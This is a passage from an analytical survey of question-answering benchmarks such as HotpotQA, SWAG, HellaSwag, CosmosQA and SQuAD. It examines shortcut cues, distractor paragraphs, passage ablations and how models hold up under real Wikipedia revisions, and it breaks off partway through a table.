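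These models usually saw only the two or three supporting sentences, so the experiment tested comparison, not the search for evidence. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried to measure whether the comparing word influenced the models' answers more than less relevant words did. With one standard method, the expected pattern appeared mostly in the larger models, and with another, mostly in the smaller ones. Because the two methods disagreed, the swapped questions are better evidence of what the models used.

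### Plausible distractors for large language models

The adversarial paragraphs that misled models in 2019 did not mislead the three large language models that Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*. The test used 2,000 AddDoc examples, with a few worked examples in the prompt. Adding the adversarial paragraphs changed F1 from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama 2 13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama 2 70B, and left Mixtral at 58.0.

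Other tests still found signs of shortcuts. Llama 2 13B scored 44.2 F1 on HotpotQA questions with the linking paragraph missing, compared with 68.7 on a set with complete passages. The researchers also asked it each step as a separate question. It failed at least one step for about 20% of the multi-hop questions it got right, compared with close to 50% for the earlier models that Tang and colleagues tested in 2021. In 25% of all cases, Llama answered both steps correctly but the whole question wrongly, so it also had trouble combining facts it could find.

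Bhuiya and colleagues wrote distractor paragraphs that together form a complete chain of reasoning to a wrong answer. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 overhead-view vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The real paragraphs identify the game as *Spy Hunter* and the remake's creator as Adam Dawes. A fake paragraph introduces *Road Blaster*, a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Atari, and another credits its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields". Only the developer's name, a detail in the first step, rules him out.

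To make such pairs, the researchers split a question into two steps, changed a detail in one of them, and had GPT-4 write matching paragraphs, which replaced irrelevant paragraphs in the passage. They found no contradictions in 100 examples with changed names, and discarded 13 of the 132 examples with other changes. People had no difficulty finding the correct answers.

| Model | Original F1 | With plausible distractors | Relative change |
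|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | −26% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | −21% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | −29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | −32% |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 | −24% |

With four fake paragraphs instead of two, GPT-3.5's loss grew to 45%. GPT-4 lost 14 points in that setting.

The models may have made these errors without skipping a step, since reaching Jonathan Fields by the false route requires connecting *Road Blaster* with its remake. Scores for both Llama models and Mixtral fell more when the fake paragraphs formed a connected route than when they came from unrelated ones, which suggests that these models followed links between paragraphs but checked the details too loosely. GPT-3.5, however, did slightly worse with unrelated paragraphs. The score for Longformer, the smaller model trained on HotpotQA, fell most when all the fakes imitated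 the second step, as expected of a model that matches words near the answer.

These results date from before models trained to reason at length became common, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current systems. Newer models can also skip steps by recalling answers from memory, as Gemini's surprisingly good HotpotQA scores without passages suggest. MuSiQue is still used to test multi-hop reasoning. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses all 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's development set and counts a model's final answer as correct if it exactly matches an accepted one. This scoring gives the same credit to a model that remembered the answer as to one that worked through the steps.

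### What the label guarantees

The label "multi-hop" means only that a dataset's creators intended each question to combine several facts. In HotpotQA, the label is most reliable for comparison questions that need a value for each item being compared, and least reliable for bridge questions whose last step has only one plausible answer. The label is more reliable in MuSiQue because its creators tested the links between steps, although they did so with particular models and some shortcuts remained.

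The number of supporting sentences is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's score should drop when a passage is edited. Before attributing a drop on HotpotQA to multi-step reasoning, an experimenter has to show that the affected questions needed the edited paragraph.

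## Whether commonsense questions need the passage

A multi-hop question has a shortcut when the passage contains only one plausible answer. A commonsense question can have a shortcut that doesn't require the passage at all, because everyday knowledge may be enough to pick the most likely option.

### How the datasets are built

For CosmosQA, Huang and colleagues paid workers to write questions about the causes and effects of events, likely facts, and what would have happened otherwise. In one blog post, the writer has a headache. She had so much fun chatting with friends on Saturday night that she forgot to sleep, and went to bed around 7 a.m. The question is what might have happened if she had not chatted with them, and the correct option is that she would not have got up with a headache. The writer never says what caused the headache, so the reader has to know that missing sleep can cause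 one and work out that she would have slept if she had skipped the chat. The best model in the study chose the option that she would have been lonely and stayed up all night.

That question needs the passage, because the question itself does not mention a headache. Another CosmosQA question asks why a blogger needed someone to dress them every morning. The options are a dislike of effort, a physical disability, being bad at doing one's own hair, and none of the above. A disability is the most likely reason almost anyone would need this help, so a reader can answer correctly without seeing the post.

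For ReCoRD, Zhang and colleagues used the opening paragraphs and bullet points of each news article as the passage, and made questions by removing a name from a sentence later in the article. One article reports a lawsuit claiming that Led Zeppelin took "Stairway to Heaven" from the song "Taurus". The reader has to name the song that sounds almost identical to parts of "Stairway to Heaven". Zhang and colleagues excluded sentences that shared any three-word sequence with the passage, then removed the 68% of questions that an existing reading model could answer. They judged that 75 of 100 questions sampled from the finished dataset needed commonsense. Under Schlegel and colleagues' labelling scheme, the share of questions needing outside knowledge was only 38%.

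MCScript uses stories about routine activities to test knowledge of how such activities usually go. About 27% of its questions need commonsense, compared with about half in its successor, MCScript2.0.

SWAG and HellaSwag have no real passage. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built SWAG from pairs of consecutive video captions and asked models to finish the second. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the correct ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) added longer items from the how-to website WikiHow in HellaSwag.

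| Dataset | Text before the question | Source of the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | Blog paragraph, about 70 words | Paid workers |
| ReCoRD | News extract, about 170 words | Other names in the passage |
| MCScript | Everyday story, about 200 words | Paid workers |
| SWAG | One caption and the start of the next | A small language model |
| HellaSwag | A caption, or up to three sentences of a how-to article | GPT, OpenAI's first large language model |

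### How wrong options give the answer away

In an extractive dataset, the wrong answers are other stretches of the same passage. In a multiple-choice dataset, someone has to write them, and they may differ from the correct answer in length, grammar or choice of words. They may also describe something that would be unlikely in any situation. SWAG's makers tried to remove differences of style by adversarial filtering, which works as follows:

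1. A language model writes a large pool of wrong endings for each question (1,023 in SWAG).
2. The researchers split the questions at random and train a classifier on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, they replace wrong endings that the classifier spots easily with ones that fool it.
4. They repeat this with new splits until the classifier stops getting worse.
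5. People check the result and remove wrong endings that make sense.

The classifiers' accuracy on SWAG fell from about 60% to near chance. But Zellers and colleagues filtered only for style, and deliberately left in endings that are unlikely in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose. For 100 questions, they later asked people to compare the correct ending with the wrong one their best model chose. In about a third of the judgements, the wrong ending was malformed or implausible in any context, so its fault was visible without the context.

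BERT came out soon afterwards and scored 86.7% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. In the HellaSwag study, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, and it scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%, so the choice of words was enough to identify many of the correct endings.

To find the source of this cue, HellaSwag repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell much below 75% on endings from SWAG's original small language model, regardless of the number of rounds, but it fell below 30% on endings written by GPT. The small model's endings evidently had a style that BERT could recognise. HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them, which reduced BERT's score to 47.3%, while people scored 95.6%.

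This made HellaSwag hard for BERT, but newer models can recognise GPT's endings. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set. It found utterly implausible wrong options in 85.1% of questions, including one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It also found language errors in 24.1% of correct options, and in at least one wrong option for 68.6% of questions. Part of that gap arises because each question has three wrong options. If each independently had a 24.1% chance of an error, 56% of questions would have at least one.

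Chizhov and colleagues removed the context or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text, and about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same. When choosing from a list of options, Qwen 2.5 32B scored about 92% with the context and 70% without it, and OLMo 2 32B scored 86% and 50%. Option length was one of the cues, as Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct option was the longest and 59% otherwise. Chizhov and colleagues attribute the results to flaws in the benchmark, although a model that had memorised the questions could also answer them without the context.

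CosmosQA has a different option cue, which is that "None of the above" is right only about 9% of the times it appears. To fix 2,369 questions that workers found too easy, Huang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above", which then became the right answer. They also put it in place of a wrong option in 70% of the other 33,219 questions. A program that never chose "None of the above" and otherwise guessed would score about 29% instead of 25%.

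### Removing the passage, the question or both

Sugawara and colleagues included five multiple-choice datasets in their ablation study: RACE, SWAG, MultiRC, MCTest (short fictional stories) and ARC (science questions). In one test, they gave BERT only the answer options. The last row of the table shows BERT's retention above chance in that test.

| Accuracy | RACE | SWAG | MCTest | ARC | MultiRC |
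|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Full text | 68.8% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Options only | 34.9% | 62.1% | 35.3% | 29.9% | 57.2% |
| Retention above chance, options only | 23% | 61% | 16% | 18% | 26% |

SWAG stands out for how much its options give away, as one would expect from machine-written endings. RACE's options, which come from school exams, give away much less. BERT scored 71.7% on SWAG when only the context was missing, and 74.9% when Sugawara and colleagues also trained it without the context, almost exactly the HellaSwag study's earlier result.

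Sugawara and colleagues suspected that BERT had an unfair advantage on SWAG because BERT and the model that wrote the endings had trained on the same books. This cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT had also trained on those books, yet BERT could not reliably recognise GPT's endings.

Huang and colleagues ran the equivalent tests on CosmosQA. BERT scored 67.1% with the full input, 64.5% without the question, 55.9% without the passage and 40.3% with the answer options alone. Removing the question lowers the score so little because many questions ask what happened before or after an event, which a model can often infer from the passage and options. Without the passage, BERT kept 73% of its advantage over random guessing, although Huang and colleagues count 93.8% of the questions as requiring commonsense reasoning about the passage.

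BERT may succeed without the passage by using commonsense knowledge rather than a surface cue. Choosing the disability as the reason for needing help with dressing takes knowledge of everyday life, which the dataset is meant to test. A question can therefore require commonsense even if it can be answered without reading the passage. The 40.3% score is better evidence of a flaw in the options, because BERT had no question to apply its knowledge to.

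Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed information from the training data instead. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, they trained BERT on incomplete or shuffled text and tested it on ordinary questions with their passages.

| What BERT received in training | MCScript | MCScript2.0 | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.7% | 83.9% | 75.6% | 64.7% |
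| Passage words shuffled | 86.5% | 81.6% | 63.2% | 56.6% |
| No question | 84.5% | 80.2% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| No passage | 76.8% | 73.6% | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Options only | 72.5% | 68.1% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

These scores show that little of BERT's performance depended on learning to use passages. When trained without them, BERT kept 71% of its lead over guessing on MCScript and 70% on MCScript2.0. Training on passages was no more important for MCScript2.0, even though it has nearly twice the share of commonsense questions. The scores do not show how many questions a model can answer without the passage, because BERT had the passage during the test and may have benefited from it. Always choosing the longest option scores 55.0% on MCScript and 58.7% on MCScript2.0, so length explains only a small part of these results.

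### Anonymised vocabulary

Multiple-choice datasets seem demanding when words are replaced with numbered symbols. In a test by Sugawara and colleagues, BERT fell to 26.1% on RACE, 25.5% on SWAG and 25.3% on MCTest, all close to guessing, but kept about two thirds of its score on SQuAD. They concluded that multiple-choice datasets might be better able than extractive ones to require understanding beyond pattern matching. They reasoned that the correct option often shares few words with the passage, so a model cannot find it by matching symbols.

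BERT scored 62.1% on SWAG when given only the options, but fell to chance when given the whole text in anonymised form. Anonymisation must therefore have removed the cues in the options too, since a model cannot tell that an ending is odd without knowing what its words mean. The drop shows that BERT needed word meanings, but it could have used them to compare the options rather than to understand the passage.

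MultiRC had a relative drop of only 26.7%, but it may not be an exception. BERT's anonymised score was 57.2%, exactly what it got from the options alone. A model labels each MultiRC option right or wrong, so BERT may have given the more common label every time in both tests. If so, the drop was small because this kind of guessing scores high on MultiRC, and BERT lost its whole advantage over guessing.

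### Drops under passage and question edits

Si and colleagues also edited the passages by adding the question and its wrong options, with the words scrambled, to the end of each one. In one MCScript story, the narrator wakes up at 7:00, and the answer options are "9:00 am" and "seven o'clock". The added jumble includes "9", "am", "wake" and "morning", but it contains no statement, so the correct answer stays the same.

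With the scrambled text, BERT's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 36.2% on MCScript and from 83.9% to 41.2% on MCScript2.0, both below the 50% expected from guessing. On RACE's high-school questions it fell from 64.7% to 34.5%, still above chance. Accuracy fell more on the datasets about everyday routines, but harder inference is a poor explanation, because the scrambled text does not interfere with the evidence or any step of reasoning. BERT was apparently matching the options to words in the passage. When Si and colleagues instead replaced MCScript's wrong options with scrambled sentences from the passage, BERT scored 14.5%, so it usually chose gibberish over the correct answer.

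In *RUPBench*, Wang and Zhao (2024) compared seven newer models on 15 reasoning datasets. They applied nine kinds of edit meant to leave the answer unchanged, including typos, letters replaced with symbols, rearranged sentences, irrelevant details and inserted web addresses. They report that performance dropped most on commonsense and arithmetic questions, and suggest that these depend on specific contextual knowledge and precise calculation, which edits easily disrupt. Averaging their results for each dataset gives the following relative drops.

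| Type of reasoning | Datasets | Average drop, seven models | Average drop, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Commonsense | 9 | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Commonsense without NumerSense | 8 | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| Knowledge | 1 | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Logical | 3 | 7.1% | 6.4% |

Much of the commonsense drop comes from NumerSense, in which a model fills in a missing number. One edited example has four web addresses and a social media handle inserted into a seven-word sentence, and one small model lost 93.9% of its score on the dataset. Without NumerSense, the average commonsense drop is close to that for the academic knowledge test MMLU. For GPT-4o, the two were almost equal even with NumerSense included. The logical datasets, which include questions from law and business school admission tests, had the smallest drops, so the size of the drop does not obviously depend on the amount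 of reasoning required.

Most of the commonsense datasets in RUPBench also have no passage, so the edit changes the question. "Where do apples form on an apple tree?" becomes "Where deux apple's form on an appel tree?" CosmosQA is the only dataset discussed above that RUPBench includes, and its average drop was 3.8%. None of the published examples comes from CosmosQA, so it is unclear whether the edits changed its passages, its questions or both. The drop may be small partly because a few typos damage a smaller share of a paragraph than of a single sentence. The option cues described above may also have helped, because an edit to the passage leaves them in place.

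The number of options distorts the comparison further. GPT-4o lost about 17% of its lead over guessing on both QASC, a science dataset with eight options, and ETHICS, a set of moral judgements with two. But its relative drop in score was 14.5% on QASC and 7.8% on ETHICS, because guessing scores 12.5% on QASC and 50% on ETHICS.

*HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) tests 41 models on seven variants of HellaSwag-style questions, with 11,200 cases in all. Some variants change the context, while others change the options or what the model has to find. GPT-4o scored 90.0% on the original questions and 76.1% on the variants. People scored 96.0% and 96.9%, so the variants were no harder for them.

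Models handled restatement best and negation worst. Negation changes the task, while restatement rewords the problem and so is closer to a passage edit that keeps the meaning. The overall drop therefore overstates how fragile the models are to such edits. The study did not investigate why scores fell, and it has no extractive dataset for comparison, so a model that has trouble with negated questions might have the same trouble on SQuAD.

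## Robustness to real Wikipedia revisions across datasets

Researchers, or programs they write, make most of the passage edits in robustness tests, so the size of a performance drop depends partly on which edits they chose. Wikipedia's volunteers reword, extend, shorten and sometimes vandalise articles without designing these edits as tests, and the site keeps every version. Wu and colleagues used these versions to edit passages from six datasets by one method, which allows a fairly direct comparison of extractive, multi-hop and numerical questions. The results in the study's 2025 preprint and 2026 published version differ considerably.

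### From revision history to test set

The method starts from a dataset's development set and has five steps:

1. Collect the full revision history of every article that the passages come from, and strip out the formatting.
2. Compare each revision with the one before it, and keep the paragraphs that an editor modified, as long as the old and new texts both exceed 500 characters.
3. Look for the dataset's passages among the old paragraphs, accepting only word-for-word matches.
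4. Replace each matched passage with the same paragraph from the next revision. If a passage matches at several points in the history, pick one at random.
5. Keep the questions whose reference answers all still appear somewhere in the new paragraph. For SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, the tempting wrong answers must still appear.

Models then answer the same questions with the old passage and with the new one. The result is the relative change in F1, or in inclusion match for chat models.

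Two datasets needed special treatment. DROP does not record which article a passage came from, so Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini guess the title. In HotpotQA, they replaced only the paragraphs that contain supporting sentences.

The method works only for passages taken from Wikipedia, which excludes RACE and the commonsense datasets. It covers SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0, HotpotQA, DROP, BoolQ and the English part of TyDi QA, a multilingual extractive dataset.

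### Small drops on SQuAD

On SQuAD, Wu and colleagues tested sixteen encoder-only models, all versions of BERT or its successors trained on the dataset's ordinary text. These models answer by marking a span in the passage instead of writing their own text.

| Relative change in F1, sixteen models | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0, all | SQuAD 2.0, answerable | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
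| Best result | −0.21% | −0.41% | −1.42% | +1.71% |
| Average | −0.54% | −0.94% | −2.20% | +0.29% |
| Worst result | −1.00% | −1.52% | −3.06% | −0.56% |

The answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 come from SQuAD 1.1, yet the edits reduced the models' performance about four times as much on them as on SQuAD 1.1. This is likely because a SQuAD 2.0 model that becomes less sure after an edit may decline to answer, whereas a SQuAD 1.1 model often still names the right span. Ten of the sixteen models did better on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions after the edits, which fits this explanation.

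Some of these gains are accidental. One passage lists three sources of tumour antigens, and the question asks for a fourth. A BERT model answered with the third source. An editor then added detail about which cancers a virus causes. Although this was irrelevant to the question, BERT correctly abstained on the revised passage.

A net drop is therefore a balance of losses and gains. Let s be the original score, a the share of correct answers that an edit turns wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that it turns right. Then:

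relative change = −a + b(1 − s)/s

Suppose a and b are both 5%. A model that starts at 90% drops by 4.4%, but a model that starts at 60% drops by only 1.7%, because it has more wrong answers that can turn right. The second model only looks more robust, since edits change its answers just as often. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) reports the same problem in newer language models given irrelevant text along with a task, where overall accuracy can hold steady while individual answers flip.

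The drops are also small because one revision seldom changes much. Accuracy may fall more when the text has changed more. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, compared versions of a passage by how closely they resembled the Wikipedia text that a model had trained on. Average accuracy on BoolQ fell by over 30% between the most similar versions and the least similar. That drop reflects the model's familiarity with the text as well as the effect of editing, so it isn't directly comparable to the SQuAD figures.

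### Where the edit falls

To find out what makes a revision harmful, Wu and colleagues took 384 SQuAD 2.0 cases in which at least one of the sixteen models answered correctly before the revision and incorrectly after it. They compared these with an equal number of randomly chosen cases in which every model was right both times.

The purpose of the edit made little difference. The researchers sorted the revisions into eight categories, including copy-editing, added content, simplification and vandalism, and found roughly the same mixture in both groups. Copy-editing accounted for more than 40% of the failures, but it is also the most common kind of edit. The number of bytes changed had almost no correlation with failure either. One vandal changed "World War II" to "World War V" in a passage about Jacksonville's urban sprawl. Two models had correctly declined to say what the city suffered from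 after World War I, but after the edit both answered "rapid urban sprawl".

The position of the edit mattered much more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unedited in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of each, these shares do not give the risk of failure, but they do give a ratio of odds:

(65.5 / 34.5) / (28.5 / 71.5) ≈ 4.8

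Editing the answer sentence thus went with nearly five times the odds that at least one model would fail.

Both explanations of uneven robustness predict this. Rewording the answer sentence can remove words it shares with the question, which weakens a cue, and it can also make the sentence harder to understand. In about a third of the failures, the answer sentence was intact. These are harder to attribute to misreading that sentence, since the model answered correctly before the revision when the sentence was the same, so a change elsewhere in the passage must have affected its answer.

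Text added in a revision can act as a distractor. One passage lists notable alumni of the University of Chicago, and the question asks which of them was CEO of Goldman Sachs. The answer is Jon Corzine, whom the passage introduces as "Goldman Sachs and MF Global CEO as well as former Governor of New Jersey". An editor added more financiers to the list, including Jon Winkelreid, "CEO of TPG Group and former COO of Goldman Sachs". GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B then switched their answer to Winkelreid. His name is right beside "Goldman Sachs" and close to "CEO", so he fits Weissenborn and colleagues' rule of picking a candidate of the right type near the question's words. The editor had unintentionally added much the same kind of distractor that Jia and Liang designed to mislead models.

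To check whether people could still answer these questions correctly after the edits, Wu and colleagues had two people answer 210 of them from the edited passages, with a third settling disagreements. The final answers were correct for 86% of the questions, which shows that most of the failures were on questions people could still answer. Of the 29 remaining cases, 26 were unanswerable questions, which people might also have got wrong with the original passage. The annotators never saw the original passages, so the study does not measure a drop in human accuracy that could be compared with the models' drops.

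### Challenge sets chosen for failures

The largest drops in the study come from two much smaller sets of SQuAD questions. Falcon 7B, for example, lost 28.28% on one of them. Wu and colleagues built these challenge sets by searching for revisions on which the encoder-only models failed, then keeping only the questions that at least one of those models had failed. This left 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0.

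The search could also reverse a pair of passages, treating the newer text as the "original" and the older text as the "edited" version if more models failed in that direction. Suppose revisions make half of all passages slightly harder and the other half slightly easier, so that they have no overall effect. Choosing the order of each pair after seeing the results can still make every pair show a drop.

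The preprint's appendix gives results for all the SQuAD questions with a revised passage. These results, which Wu and colleagues left out of the published version, show how much the selection matters.

| Relative change on SQuAD 1.1 | All questions with a revised passage | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | −0.98% | −11.05% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89% | −8.62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38% | −15.61% |
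| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.96% | −12.11% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.39% | −13.20% |
| Falcon 40B | −0.80% | −9.82% |

On SQuAD 2.0, Falcon 7B's loss across all questions was 5.38%, about a fifth of its loss on the challenge set.

These larger models were not used to select the challenge examples, so the selection did not by itself guarantee their losses. The losses show that newer models share many of the older models' errors. Even GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, lost between 6% and 8% on each set. But the challenge sets can't be used to estimate how often a real revision causes an error, and comparing them with ordinary test sets from other datasets would make SQuAD look far less robust than it is.

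Selection also makes the attempted remedies harder to evaluate. Wu and colleagues added about 5,300 revised training passages to the data and retrained six encoder-only models. DeBERTa's drop on the SQuAD 1.1 challenge set shrank from 15.16% to 11.23%, while RoBERTa's grew slightly, from 11.91% to 12.19%. Some improvement would be likely even without the revised passages, because the search had selected questions on which earlier copies of these models failed, and a newly trained copy makes somewhat different errors. A fair control would be a model retrained on ordinary text alone. For twelve large language models, the researchers instead added two examples to the prompt, each showing a question with its old and new passages. This reduced the drop in twelve of the twenty-four comparisons and increased it in the other twelve.

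### Results on four other datasets

For the other datasets, Wu and colleagues used every question that passed the filter, so the fair comparison is with the results on all of SQuAD. The table shows the relative change in inclusion match in the 2026 version. A dash means the paper gives no result. Each dataset's average covers the models with a result on that dataset.

| Model | BoolQ | DROP | HotpotQA | TyDi QA |
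|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.91% | −2.22% | – | −1.61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.92% | −1.69% | −2.21% | −1.51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.05% | −7.13% | −0.91% | +3.17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.81% | −9.98% | −1.73% | −9.10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −3.74% | – | −2.05% | – |
| Mistral 7B | −5.25% | −1.85% | −1.16% | – |
| OLMo 7B | −4.49% | −7.90% | −2.36% | +2.94% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −4.24% | −3.85% | −1.18% | −2.78% |
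| Qwen 2.5 14B | −3.22% | – | −1.84% | +1.38% |
| Falcon 3 7B | −5.10% | +2.04% | −0.06% | −8.82% |
| Falcon 3 10B | −3.58% | +1.80% | −1.81% | −4.22% |
| Average | −4.03% | −3.42% | −1.53% | −2.28% |
| Failures that people answered correctly | 72% | 85.7% | 88% | 87.5% |

BoolQ has the most consistent results, with every model losing between 3% and 5.3%. Every model also loses performance on HotpotQA, but by no more than 2.4%. HotpotQA has the smallest average drop of the four datasets, which would be unexpected if multi-hop questions were especially fragile.

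On DROP and TyDi QA, the models' results range from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 3%. Small test sets would produce this kind of spread, because a model with 50 correct answers loses 2% of its score when one of them turns wrong. Wu and colleagues do not say how many questions each set has, but they checked every failure on DROP and TyDi QA by hand and only 50 from each of the other two datasets, which suggests that DROP and TyDi QA had few failures. The validity figures would also fit small counts, since 85.7% is six out of seven and 87.5% is seven out of eight. The average loss is larger on TyDi QA than on HotpotQA, but of the eight models with results on both, four lost more on TyDi QA and four on HotpotQA.

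### How the results changed between versions

The preprint covered thirteen models and reported much larger drops on most datasets. The average drops were 3.89% on BoolQ, 4.71% on HotpotQA, 8.62% on TyDi QA and 22.24% on DROP. Wu and colleagues took the DROP result as a sign that natural edits seriously impair reasoning with numbers.

Some models appear in only one version, so the next table averages only those with results in both.

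| Average relative change | Models | 2025 preprint | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | −3.84% | −4.03% |
| HotpotQA | 10 | −4.71% | −1.53% |
| TyDi QA | 9 | −9.00% | −2.28% |
| DROP | 9 | −24.77% | −3.42% |

Llama 3.2 1B's performance loss on DROP fell from 43.23% in the earlier version to 9.98% in the published one, and Falcon 3 7B's 31.74% loss became a 2.04% gain. The published version does not explain these changes and no longer draws the conclusion about numerical reasoning. The SQuAD results for encoder-only models are identical in both versions, so whatever changed did not affect SQuAD.

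One possible cause is chance in building the test sets. When a passage matches several points in an article's history, the method picks one at random, and for DROP it also depends on GPT-4o mini's guesses at titles, so a second run could produce different edits to different passages. Since all the models answer the same questions, a few badly damaged passages in a small set would lower every model's score, and a second run could leave those passages out.

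A change in the answer check could also explain why the drops shrank between the preprint and the later version. They shrank by a factor of about three on HotpotQA, four on TyDi QA and seven on DROP. Answers in these three datasets are mostly names, phrases or numbers that a program can search for in the passage. BoolQ's yes/no answers can't be checked this way, and its average barely changed. We would expect this pattern if the preprint's test sets included edits that deleted the answer and the later ones did not. But both versions describe the check in the same words, so this is only a guess.

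In the published version, DROP's average is below BoolQ's. Until someone explains the change, the preprint's DROP figure is poor evidence that questions requiring arithmetic are fragile.

The preprint also included three extractive datasets that are missing from the published version. They come from AdversarialQA, a 2020 project in which people wrote questions that a reading model would get wrong. The average drops were 11.02% on the dataset written against BiDAF, 12.67% on the one against BERT and 11.06% on the one against RoBERTa. All three are more than twice the preprint's figure for HotpotQA, which is not what one would expect if reasoning datasets were fragile and extractive ones robust.

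The comparison with SQuAD is more striking because AdversarialQA's writers used SQuAD's passages and answer format. In the preprint, Mistral 7B gained 0.39% on SQuAD 1.1 and lost between 12% and 16% on the three adversarial datasets. If those figures hold up, SQuAD's robustness comes from its questions, since the source and style of the text were the same. Questions that defeat a reading model are less likely to be answerable from word overlap, so they may also leave a model with fewer cues to use after an edit. However, the preprint's drops shrank on every other extractive or multi-hop dataset that the researchers retested, except SQuAD, and they have not published new figures for the three adversarial datasets.

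### What the answer check protects

Step 5 of the method guarantees that the answer's words are still in the passage, but not that the passage still supports them. If an editor swapped Ellen Marsh and Paul Reed in the Carrow passage, both names would remain, so the question would pass even though the right answer had changed. For SQuAD, the human check suggests that such cases are uncommon.

The check suits DROP less well, because the reader often has to calculate the answer. For example, the football report gives a final score of 27-24, and the question is how many points the winners won by. If the digit 3 appears nowhere in the report, the check discards the question. If the report mentions a 3-yard run, the question stays, but that 3 has nothing to do with the answer. If an editor then corrects 24 to 21, the right answer becomes 6, but 3 is still scored as correct. Applied literally, the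 check would remove many of DROP's calculation questions and keep some others whose stored answers an edit could make wrong, so the remaining questions would be a poor sample of the numerical reasoning that DROP is meant to test.

Searching the passage for the literal answer would make no sense for BoolQ, because "yes" and "no" are judgements about the passage, not text taken from it. Wu and colleagues report BoolQ results, so they must have handled these questions in some other way, which the paper does not describe. Such a search also could not detect an edit that changes the correct answer. For example, the expected answer to whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup is "no". If the team won one and an editor added the fact, a model that read the new passage correctly would be marked wrong.

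People could answer only 72% of the sampled BoolQ failures, the lowest figure for any dataset. The sample had 50 cases, so the true share could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the invalid cases to poor original questions rather than to the edits. One example is "do you need a visa to visit oman", which has no single answer. A model that first answered such a question correctly may have been guessing, and a slight change to the passage can easily change its guess. This lowers the score without showing that the model misread anything.

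### Guessing and the size of a drop

BoolQ's drops look modest partly because relative change doesn't account for the accuracy a model could get by guessing. A fall from 80% to 76.9% is a relative drop of 3.9% (3.1 / 80), but it removes 10.3% of the model's lead over random guessing (3.1 / 30) and 17.2% of its lead over always answering "yes" (3.1 / 18).

In general, if s is the original score and c the score from guessing:

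share of lead lost = relative drop × s / (s − c)

For the BoolQ model above, s / (s − c) is 80 / 30, so the correction multiplies the relative drop by about 2.7. For extractive questions, c is close to zero, and the correction changes almost nothing. The correction is larger for weaker models. For example, a BoolQ model that scores 60% and loses 4% of its score drops 2.4 points, nearly a quarter of its ten-point lead over random guessing.

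Wu and colleagues do not give the underlying scores for these four datasets, so nobody can correct the published drops exactly. If the BoolQ models averaged 80%, their 4.03% drop would be about 10.7% of their lead over random guessing. BoolQ's drop would then be about seven times HotpotQA's, instead of less than three times. The larger gap would not show that yes/no questions require more reasoning, because BoolQ also has the weakest protection against edits that change the answer and the most questions that people cannot answer.

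Relative change can also exaggerate a drop when the original score is low. Losing four points is a 4.4% drop for a model that starts at 90% and a 10% drop for one that starts at 40%. Models tend to start lower on questions that people wrote to defeat them, so the same loss in points would be a larger percentage drop on AdversarialQA than on SQuAD. A comparison between datasets therefore needs the percentage change, the original scores and the number of answers that changed in each direction.

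### Exposure to edits

HotpotQA questions also depend on more sentences that an edit can damage. If edits make a model fail on each supporting sentence 3% of the time, independently, it fails on 3% of questions that need one supporting sentence and 5.9% of questions that need two (1 − 0.97²). The drop nearly doubles even though the model is no worse at combining facts.

The SQuAD error analysis gives a rough idea of how much exposure to edits can differ. In 28.5% of the cases that every model answered correctly both times, the editor had changed the answer sentence. If edits changed each of two supporting sentences independently at that rate, at least one would change in 49% of cases (1 − 0.715²).

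Four models have results on both SQuAD 1.1 and HotpotQA. The SQuAD figures come from the preprint's appendix, and the HotpotQA figures come from the 2026 version.

| Relative change | SQuAD 1.1 | HotpotQA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89% | −2.21% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38% | −0.91% | 2.4 |
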